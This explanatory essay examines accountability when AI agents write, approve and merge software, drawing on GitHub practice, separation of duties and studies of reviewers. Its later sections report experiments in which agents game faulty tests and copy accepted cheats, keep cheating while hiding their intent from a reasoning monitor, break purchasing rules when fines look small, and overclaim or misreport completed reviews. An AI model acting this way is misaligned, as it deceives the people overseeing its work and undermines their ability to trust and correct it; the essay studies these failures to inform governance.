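# Accountability when AI agents approve, merge and deploy software without a named person behind the decision

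## What does a person's name on a software change stand for?

Programmers keep a history of every change to shared software, and each entry carries the name of a person or an account. Many teams also require a second programmer to accept a change before it takes effect. When something breaks, colleagues use the names to see whom to ask. Since 2025, AI agents have done a growing share of this work. An AI agent is a language model with tools and permission to act over many steps, such as writing code, running commands or approving changes. Agents often work through a person's account, and then the history no longer shows who decided to make or approve a change.

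Suppose the payment system of an online shop fails at two in the morning. The engineer on call finds the fault, writes a fix and merges it, which makes it part of the shared code. Her administrator rights allow her to do this without a review. The fix charges some customers twice. At nine her manager looks up the change, sees her name and asks why she did not wake a colleague. She has an answer, good or bad, and she knows that her standing in the team may depend on it.

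An agent could make the same change. Suppose the shop has connected one to the payment system's alarms, and it runs through the same engineer's account. At two in the morning, while she sleeps, it writes the same four lines and merges them with her access rights. Customers pay twice, and at nine the manager finds the engineer's name beside the change, but this time the engineer can truthfully say that she has never seen it.

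### From commit to deployment

A change starts as a commit, a saved set of edits. Git, the program that most teams use to keep their history, writes an author's name and email address into every commit. It takes both from the settings of the computer used for the work and does not check them. A line at the end of the commit message, called a trailer, can add a co-author. Anyone with the code can later run "git blame", which lists the last author of each line in a file.

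The author then opens a pull request on a platform such as GitHub, proposing a change to shared code that others can review before it takes effect. From this point the record lists platform accounts, which are harder to fake than a Git author name because their owners must log in. Reviewers read and comment on the edited lines and, if satisfied, select "Approve" and submit the review (GitHub, *Approving a pull request with required reviews*). The approval records that an account other than the author's accepted the pull request. GitHub also stores the exact edits at the time of approval, so the approval ties one account to one version of the code, but it does not show what the approver understood. A reviewer who reads everything and submits nothing leaves no trace. Farrag and Saber (2026) found this in *Where Accountability Lives*, which followed nine events, from task assignment to deployment,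 through the documentation of four coding agents.

Automated tests usually run in the meantime. Their results appear on the pull request as status checks, normally under the name of the testing service. A person can also set a check's result. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that anyone with write access can do so unless the team has tied the check to one particular app.

The platform then logs the account that merges the change. A team can also set GitHub to merge automatically once every condition is met, so the merge may happen hours after a person last looked at the change.

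Deployment puts the merged code on live systems, where its link to a person is indirect. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, Google's May 2024 description of how it protects its own production systems, gives a fairly strict example. An isolated build system turns the source code into a program and signs a certificate that lists the sources, dependencies and build settings. The program then runs under a "service identity", an account that belongs to the service and not to any employee. An investigator who wants a name has to trace the running program to its certificate, then to the source code, and then to the people who wrote and approved that code. An enforcement check blocks a program from starting if its history does not satisfy the service's policy, even when the employee requesting the deployment is authorised to do so. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's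 book on security and reliability, explains that verifying who initiated a deployment is not enough because an authorised person can still make a mistake or mean harm.

### Why one name is often not enough

Nothing in this sequence forces anyone to wait for an approval. According to GitHub's current documentation, an administrator has to turn on required reviews. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* slightly overstates the safeguard when it describes the merge button of 2008 as staying inactive until another developer had given a thumbs up, a design that "hard-wired accountability into modern software".

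That setting is part of branch protection, a group of platform settings that block a merge into a branch until the change meets certain conditions. A branch is a line of development within the shared code, and teams commonly deploy from one main branch. A team can require a certain number of approvals, an approval from the designated owner of the code, and passing tests. It can also have GitHub cancel an approval when new edits arrive, or require that someone other than the last person to edit the change approve the latest version. These last two settings prevent an author from getting an approval and then merging further edits that no reviewer has seen.

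GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes required reviews as a way to protect important branches and reduce accidental merges. Spradlin and Lodato's chapter gives code review a larger role, as a form of multi-party authorisation in which no individual can submit a change alone. Review must therefore be compulsory, since an attacker who could opt out would do so. The reviewer must also understand the change or ask about it, because otherwise the process becomes rubber-stamping.

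Separation of duties is a control, older than software, that requires two different people for one sensitive action so that neither can complete it alone. The *SoD* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce the rule in advance, by defining roles that no one person may hold together, or at the moment of action, as in the two-person rule, where any authorised user may take the first step and any other authorised user may take the second. Required approval on a pull request enforces it at the moment of action.

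The control does not depend on suspecting anyone because, as Google reasons, limiting what one employee can do alone helps equally whether that employee is malicious, has had a password stolen or received too much access by accident. Two people who collude can still get past it. The institute's formal requirement, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is meant only to reduce the risk of wrongdoing "without collusion". According to the same text, staff who grant access should not also run the audits.

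All of this assumes that two accounts belong to two people. SLSA's *Source* requirements, part of an open standard for securing how organisations produce software, make the assumption explicit. At the highest level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change on a protected branch, and the standard defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised. It has a separate term for automation, "trusted robot", and an organisation may exempt a robot from two-party review. The standard's examples are bots that copy code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside components a project relies on.

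Self-approval occurs when the party that made a change also approves it, including through a second account or agent under its control. This defeats the purpose of the review, though the records still show an approval. GitHub prevents authors from approving their own pull requests, but it took longer to address indirect self-approval. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests, because a user could have the service supply the required approval and then merge a change that no other user had reviewed. The company left such approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. It has since applied similar reasoning to its coding agent, Copilot, by preventing a person who assigns Copilot a task from approving the resulting pull request.

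Strict approval rules also need an emergency exception. If the payment system is down and the only other engineer is on a plane, a rule that requires her approval blocks the fix until she can be reached. Google lets developers override its deployment check in an emergency, partly to restore service quickly and partly in case the check itself breaks. The developer must submit a written justification. The system logs it with a snapshot of the deployed code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's *Emergencies* guidance for reviewers still requires review of a small urgent fix, but the review is faster, and the reviewer checks the change again more thoroughly after the emergency.

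GitHub offers more ways around review. Branch protection does not apply to administrators unless the team extends it to them. GitHub's *Allow bypassing required pull requests* (2021) announced that teams can also exempt chosen people and groups from required pull requests, and gives automated processes as an example of who might need this. When an administrator overrides branch protection, the audit log records it. The monitoring company Datadog offers a rule that detects this entry, and the first instruction in its *GitHub a branch protection requirement was overridden by a repository administrator* is to find out whether the named account was authorised to make the change. The engineer in the opening example used an administrator's override at two in the morning. Nobody asked her to justify it then, and the log held only her name when her manager later checked it.

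### Accountability, responsibility and liability

What the manager does at nine o'clock is an example of what scholars of public administration call accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a narrow definition of the term so that a researcher can check whether accountability exists in a given case. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, where people used the word for almost anything good, from transparency to courteous service. In his definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

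The forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court or an audit office. The obligation can be formal or informal, but the actor must feel it, because someone who is free to give any account or none is not accountable in this sense. The consequences can be fines and dismissals, or just the discomfort of explaining oneself in public and the resulting damage to a career. Someone other than the forum may also impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and a parliament acts on it.

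Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since explanation and debate might seem to be enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. For the same reason, he denies that transparency amounts to accountability. Open records can inform a forum, but they do not ensure that one exists.

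The engineer's case meets every part of the definition. She is the actor, and her manager is a forum, as are the colleagues who review the failure later in the week. Her job obliges her to answer to them for her own decision to merge without waking anyone. She may be able to justify it, perhaps because the shop was losing sales by the minute, or she may not, perhaps because she was tired and the fix looked trivial. They can press her on why four lines of payment code seemed safe, and conclude that she chose badly or that anyone would have done the same. She may lose her administrator rights, a promotion, or some of her colleagues' trust.

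The record contains very little of this beyond her name on the merge, which identifies the actor to the forum. The obligation, the questioning and the consequences come from her employment and the people around her. A name on a software change is shorthand for all of that, and the shorthand works as long as the name belongs to a person who made the decision.

Accountability differs from responsibility and liability. Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". Here, responsibility means being the party to whom an act or outcome is properly attributed, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. If no customer had noticed the double charge, the engineer would still have been responsible for it, but in practice accountable to nobody. Liability is a legal duty to compensate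 for harm or to bear a penalty. It may well fall on the shop, which has to return the money, even if the engineer never has to explain herself. Her manager may have to account to the directors for a fix that the manager neither wrote nor saw.

### Where an agent appears in the record

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that has access to tools and runs in a loop to fulfil a goal. A surrounding program sends the model the task. If the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, such as to read a file or run the tests, the program carries it out, sometimes after asking the user for permission. It then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete. A user can allow a tool always,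 one use at a time or never. An agent with broad permissions may go from an alarm to a merged fix without a person seeing any step in between.

An AI agent's work can then enter the history under a person's account, often without anyone intending to hide anything. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that commits by OpenAI's Codex appear under the developer's own GitHub login. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project that turned a mathematical proof into computer-checkable form. The project's early agent sessions inherited the Git settings of the machines they ran on and committed as the machines' owners. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) describes some tools that leave signatures in commit messages or add a tag such as "(aider)" after the developer's name, and "silent" agents that leave only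 the person's name.

Other agents work under their own accounts. GitHub's Copilot signs its commits as author and lists the person who assigned the task as co-author, and the agent Devin commits as a bot. Farrag and Saber point out that under GitHub's terms, a human must set up a machine account and its owner is ultimately responsible for what the machine does. A single product can mix the two arrangements. By default, Claude Code names the model as co-author in its commits but posts its replies to reviewers under the user's own account, with a label in the text.

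The work can also appear under an account that isn't tied to one person. Cursor, another coding tool, lets a team take over an automation that one member set up, which then runs under the team's shared service account. A reader who sees that account on a merge can tell which team to contact, but can't tell who configured the automation or who last changed its instructions unless someone has kept a separate record.

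GitHub says the developer who hits "Merge" is accountable for code that a model helped to write. By that rule, the developer who merged the change on the first night at the online shop is accountable for it. On the second night no developer hit "Merge", though the manager still has a failed change with a name on it and a meeting scheduled. When the actor is an agent, which of Bovens's elements of accountability still apply: the duty to explain, the questioning, the judgement, the consequences, or none of them, leaving only the name?

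## What holds people back from skipping review or approving their own work?

The engineer at the online shop could use her administrator's override any day, but she usually asks for a review anyway, so something other than the software holds her back.

Several pressures could hold an engineer back from skipping review or approving her own work. She knows that somebody may ask her to explain a change, so she looks for an explanation while she writes the code, and sometimes finds that she doesn't have one. Her colleagues judge her by her code, and her manager can withhold a promotion. She may take pride in careful work that nobody will ever check. She and her colleagues also depend on each other to review changes properly. A team can lose one of these pressures and keep the others, because a sanction requires someone with power over her, a reputation requires colleagues who remember, and pride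 requires no audience.

### What engineers say about it

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, asked engineers about these pressures and then watched others review code. They interviewed 16 engineers in ten countries, without asking directly about inner motives, because people tend to give flattering answers to such questions. In February 2024 they ran four two-hour online focus groups with 23 more engineers, hired through a freelance marketplace. In the first hour, each group reviewed Python code the researchers had written. In one group, juniors reviewed seniors' work. In the other three, outsiders could see the feedback, several teams shared the code, or the code was hard to follow. The second hour covered ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of the participants had brought from their own work.

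The interviews yielded four "intrinsic drivers" of accountability: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code, and reputation. The first three can work without anyone watching. One engineer said "no one will ask me if the code is not clean", but she kept it clean so that newcomers could understand the project. Concern for reputation was often hard to separate from fear of a sanction. One engineer wanted his code to keep him out of the bottom fifth of developers in case his employer cut that many. Another cared more about her professional image than her salary because she thought a good image would eventually raise her salary.

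Alami and colleagues found mostly inner motives, which is unsurprising because they were looking for them. *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), an earlier study that drew on 12 of the same interviews, has more on how employers hold engineers accountable, such as periodic staff reviews in which a manager goes through an engineer's code and designs. It also found that engineers who expect a code review write their code to meet their colleagues' expectations. If so, code review can improve a change before a reviewer opens it.

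In the focus groups, participants began to talk about quality as something they owed each other. One said of approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". Most had named pride as an important motive in an earlier questionnaire, but they played it down during the review because it got in the way of agreement. Concern for reputation faded less, and one participant explained that spotting something the others had missed would improve their impression of him.

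This evidence is about what engineers feel, or say they feel. Nobody in the study had to choose between waiting for a reviewer and merging alone, and freelancers who meet for a single online session have little reputation to lose with one another. The researchers point out that their code samples were simpler than industrial code, and that a live conversation differs from the written comments most teams exchange over hours or days. The study makes it plausible that these pressures exist, but it doesn't show how many skipped reviews they prevent.

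### When ChatGPT did the reviewing

The participants all used language models daily, and many of them thought ChatGPT's reviews were good. One said it had raised security points he might not have thought of. But they still did not feel answerable to it. One would take its suggestions less seriously than a coworker's, "simply because you cannot hold the model accountable". Another expected less accountability because "there is no reputation in the game", and a third said praise from a machine would not give him the same joy. Several were happy to use the model as a first filter before a colleague reviewed the change.

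Some of their complaints are now out of date. ChatGPT had only the code that the researchers gave it, and one participant objected that it did not know the rest of the codebase, which a current coding agent can search. Engineers may also care more about a model's reviews as those reviews improve. But however good the model is, using it in place of a human reviewer removes one of the two people who put their names to a change. A participant whose code ChatGPT reviewed pointed out that she would now be the only person responsible.

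*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found something similar but described it less bleakly. Engineers in that study treated accountability in peer review as a kind of social contract. When a language model reviewed their code, they still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards instead of their peers. Some also found the model's criticism easier to take. On this account, engineers keep their pride and integrity when the reviewer changes, but lose the part of accountability that depended on other people. Interviews are a poor way to find out how much pride alone can do when an engineer is in a hurry to finish.

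### When having to answer improves a decision

An engineer can feel fully accountable and still decide badly. Psychologists have studied how accountability affects judgement since the 1980s, mostly in laboratories. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce people's biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse, depending on the conditions. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

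*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows what happens when one of these conditions is missing. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to defend their answers in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers told some of them that this person was liberal, told others that the person was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before recording their positions on paper, and the other half wrote down their thoughts afterwards.

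People who knew their audience's views shifted their own views towards those of the audience. People who did not know those views and had not yet taken a position considered more sides of the question and tried to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort justifying it, and did so even more when they expected to have to defend it.

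Code review can produce each of these reactions. If a reviewer always complains about variable names and never asks what happens when a payment fails, authors will soon concentrate on naming variables well. A reviewer whose questions are harder to predict gives the author a reason to think about failed payments while writing the code. Once the pull request is open, the author has a position to defend and may respond to questions by defending it. The engineer who merged her fix at two in the morning is in that situation when her manager questions her at nine. If she gives an excellent reason for not waking a colleague, her manager still can't tell whether she thought of it at the time.

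A known audience can also sway professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever the people they answered to would find acceptable, and it did not always make them rely on the most accurate information.

It also matters whether people answer for their process or for the outcome. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss this choice for intelligence analysts, who can be judged by how they reached a forecast or by whether it came true. In software, a required approval is a rule about process, whereas the manager's meeting at nine takes place because the outcome was bad. Judging people by outcomes alone is unfair when luck plays a large part, and it encourages them to manipulate the results. Division managers at the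 food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next, so they adjusted the timing of shipments to make sure they did. Rules about process, however, can turn into a ritual performed for outsiders, with what Tetlock and Mellers call "mutual backscratching" among those who are meant to check each other.

Returning favours can therefore encourage either careful or careless review. Two engineers who read each other's changes carefully have a good reason to continue, since each benefits from the other's care. The same is true of two engineers who approve each other's changes within a minute, because if one starts asking questions, she will wait longer for her own approvals. In both cases, GitHub's records show two different accounts on every change. The quick approvals come close to collusion, which separation of duties cannot prevent, although the engineers would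 probably see them as helping each other.

### Relying on the machine, or on each other

Reviewers relied on automated tools long before those tools could write reviews. For example, a reviewer may read code less closely if the automated tests pass. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on an automated aid, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though better evidence against it was available.

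Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability as a remedy on two groups of people. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed this up in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), an experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. This is some of the better evidence that accountability improves checking, because the researchers measured mistakes rather than relying on self-reports. These participants were answering for performance or accuracy, so a company that holds its reviewers accountable only for how quickly they clear the queue has little reason to expect fewer missed faults.

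People can rely on one another in a similar way. Diffusion of responsibility means that a person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students talked over an intercom and heard one of the speakers apparently having a seizure. Before the speaker was cut off, 85% of those who believed that only they could hear it sought help, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were also listening. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* extends the idea to people who oversee automated systems and assume that something or someone else would have caught a serious fault earlier.

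A pull request lets everyone involved rely on someone else to catch mistakes. The author expects the reviewer to find them, the reviewer assumes that the author tested the change, and both can see that the automated checks have passed. But the focus group participants said that approving a change made them feel more responsible for it. This may be compatible with the intercom experiment, because the students there were strangers and nobody had asked any one of them in particular to help, whereas an approval attaches one person's account to a specific change. On that explanation, a request to one colleague should get more attention than the same request to a team of eight. Even so, the focus groups recorded a feeling and the experiment recorded behaviour, which is a reason to give the experiment more weight.

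### Code review as people practise it

Studies of actual reviews, nearly all from before agents wrote much code, suggest that human reviewers set a lower standard for judging agents than a careful person under useful pressure would.

Reviewers comment mostly on things other than defects. Farrag and Saber collect the figures from several older studies. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft into nine categories, and defects came fourth with 14%, behind code improvements with 29%. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka and colleagues, reports that about 15% of comments concerned possible defects, while at least half concerned maintainability. Reviews also tend to be brief. Sadowski and colleagues found that over 80% of changes at Google went through at most one round of comments, and that 70% were merged within 24 hours of the author's first request for review.

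Each of these figures comes from a single company, and they probably understate what review achieves. A comment about maintainability can prevent a later defect. More importantly, a count of comments leaves out the mistakes that authors corrected beforehand because they knew a colleague would look, which is the effect the interviewed engineers described. A quick approval may also be adequate for a two-line change.

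Some evidence suggests that reviewers' participation affects software quality. McIntosh and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and found more defects after release in components where reviewers had participated little in reviewing changes, including approving them without discussion. Doğan describes a similar study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 GitHub projects, in which more reviewing and more participation were associated with fewer later issues and security bugs. Neither result proves that reviewers prevented the defects, because code that nobody knows well may get both thin reviews and bad changes. Still, both results are what one would expect if a second person's attention does some good and a bare approval does less.

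Programmers often approve a change with only the letters LGTM, for "looks good to me", and researchers have named the superficial review behind such an approval the "LGTM smell". *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that reviewers left no comment on 64.7% of them. The researchers then read a sample of reviews by hand and judged those without comments to be superficial 3.5 times as often as those with comments.

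Pull requests without comments also tended to receive more commits after approval. Unless the team has GitHub cancel outdated approvals, the reviewer may never have seen those commits. However, Gön and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the associated issues had to be reopened. This is only partly reassuring, because a change can solve the problem it was meant to solve but break something else, and the team would then normally open a new issue instead of reopening the old one.

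An agent that approves a change without comment is thus doing what human reviewers did on most pull requests in those five projects. Finding out whether it is a worse reviewer than the people it would replace would mean comparing them on the same kinds of change, with the same deadlines, and counting the faults each lets through. The agent may well let through fewer. But catching faults is only one of the things the engineer's colleague contributed. The colleague who typed "LGTM" after ten seconds also knew that someone could ask about it the next day, and the comparison wouldn't show whether anything similar affects an agent.

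## Which of these pressures act on an AI agent?

When the manager at the online shop asks about the first double charge, the woman who merged the fix answers, and she remembers merging it. After the second double charge, the agent that merged the fix is no longer running, because its session (a single run of the model with its own conversation) ended once the fix was live. The manager can start a new session with the same model, but it won't have the previous night's conversation unless someone supplies it.

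A few things do carry over between sessions. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any text, stay the same while it works. The agent receives the operator's instructions at the start of every session. Some agents also write notes to memory files, which they read in later sessions. The program that runs the agent may save a transcript of its messages and tool calls, but this affects a later session only if someone feeds it back in. The manager's response to the double charge can change the agent's future behaviour only through one of these, or by changing the agent's permissions.

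### Punishing a session that has ended

A sanction deters people because they think about it beforehand. While the engineer decides whether to wake a colleague, she can weigh the loss of her administrator rights, since she will still be there to lose them. If the manager revokes the agent's rights at nine, later sessions can do less damage, but the session that merged the fix loses nothing. A threat written into that session's instructions might still have changed what it did, because a model responds to the text it receives.

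*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how statements about audits and fines affect models' compliance. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down and a regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for the order and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. When told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% compliance to 34% and Gemma 4 from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%. Gemini returned to 100% when told that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

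Okamoto and her co-authors compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they took it as a price. The purchasing assistant's behaviour may have a simpler explanation. The company would have paid the fine, so a small fine was just another cost to an agent instructed to save money, and the agent itself had nothing to lose. Each of these percentages is based on at most 25 trials. News of a peer's punishment, by contrast, increased compliance. With a more softly worded rule and the same small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, and 92% of the time when it also read that a peer had been fined. An operator who writes penalties into an agent's instructions therefore needs to test them on the model in use, because they may reduce compliance.

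A developer can go further and retrain the model, changing its weights so that every session on the new version responds differently to similar situations. When a company dismisses a careless engineer, her colleagues may become more careful, but the company can't quickly change how all of them behave. Because every copy of the model has the same weights, a fault that the developer misses is present in all of them.

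The online shop can't retrain a model it rents, but it can rewrite the instructions, narrow the permissions or switch to another model. It can also report the failure and hope that the developer acts. Even retraining doesn't always have the intended effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and training penalised the signs it found. Under strong training, the model went on cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed any intention to cheat.

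### Reciprocity, and who checks the whole

Engineers can repay each other's careful reviews or quick approvals because they keep working together, but an agent session that approves a change normally ends too soon for that. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) looked for reciprocity in a game of 60 shared rounds, which gave it time to develop. Each partner chose one of nine positions, where a higher position brought a larger reward and a greater risk of a loss, and the midpoint of their choices decided the result for both. The study compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

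Partners moved towards each other's choices in both groups. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable response to it. The credit and blame that agents assigned to themselves did not predict how far they compromised, once the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners started. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama-3.3-70B, with assigned personalities that may have made them rigid. The game also did not involve reviewing code, so these results are only weak evidence that agents lack reciprocity.

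The evidence on diffusion of responsibility is better. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the finished program showed which goal the agents had sacrificed. The study ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

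With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because they less often ran the assembled program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing patients, and less often tried to repair it when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the average gap. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so they don't treat that share as proof of cause.

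They also tried several remedies. One required the project manager to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. A group chat added 12.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and its effect ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification and added 32 points.

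The safety lead helped much less on another job, which involved a program that recommends news articles and must choose between popularity and accuracy. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model. On average, a lead alone recovered only 1.5 of those points, and a lead with a specification recovered 8.5. All the models came from one developer, and within each team every member ran on the same model.

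The sepsis result resembles that of the intercom experiment with students. But nobody was going to question the safety lead afterwards, and nothing would have happened to it if patients had died. It had a task that covered the whole system and the authority to carry it out. In a human team, naming an owner ensures that someone looks at the whole system and gives others someone to question. This evidence suggests that an agent can sometimes look at the whole system without being answerable to anyone.

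### When one agent sees another get away with it

Engineers learn what their team tolerates by watching what gets merged. Vaid's own experiments tested whether agents do something similar with reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

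Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also rose among lone agents when Vaid told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In that group, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so.

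Catching a cheat did not reliably stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it, and 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had received a penalty. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so a visible sanction does influence other agents, though most still cheated.

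Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The record also gave them working code that passed the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. The second explanation fits the rejected cheats better. It matters for code review because a rejected pull request normally stays on the platform, where later agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

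The timing of a warning also mattered. When the record carried no labels, a warning from an honest teammate in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 (64%) to 18 of 84 (21%). Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Ending a session can even help, because it removes bad examples as well as corrections from the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All of these results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often chains of cheating begin in ordinary work.

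### Something like pride, and a reputation for the model

One model in Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is the closest parallel to the engineer who kept her code clean although nobody would ask about it. Training produced this disposition, and it makes no difference to the shop whether anything like pride comes with it. In Okamoto's purchasing experiment, three other models, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, were similarly steady, following a plainly worded requirement at least 90% of the time whatever the penalty.

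A disposition that holds in one setting can fail in another. The Claude models that caught most sepsis cases when working alone caught far fewer when working in teams. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So the shop would learn little about how an agent would behave on its payment system from a good score on somebody else's test.

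Any reputation an agent earns belongs mainly to its model, since one session is much like the next. Compliance among the twelve purchasing assistants ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% over the main set of conditions, and Okamoto and colleagues conclude that choosing a model is a governance decision. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a buyer has to measure compliance directly. If enough buyers do, a developer has a commercial reason to retrain or withdraw a bad model. Reputation then puts pressure on the developer's staff, who can worry about losing customers, and affects the agent only through the next version.

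### Asking the agent what it did

An agent will answer the manager's questions at any hour, but a new session can only construct an explanation from the records it receives. The original session, if someone reopens it, has the whole conversation, but its explanation is also newly generated and may leave out what actually produced the decision. The manager couldn't be sure of the engineer's reasons either. It is easier to test whether an agent correctly reports what it did than whether it correctly reports why.

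Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran this test on twelve models. They gave agents five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers then compared each final report with the transcript. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

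Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects that the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. The prompts had asked agents to report how they scoped their review, so the agents had been told that they would have to give an account. Smyth and colleagues did not find that this request was enough to produce careful work or an honest report, though their study had no comparison group without it.

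The evidence from ordinary development work is milder. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected, 69% overstated the work's success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place and the pull request had not changed.

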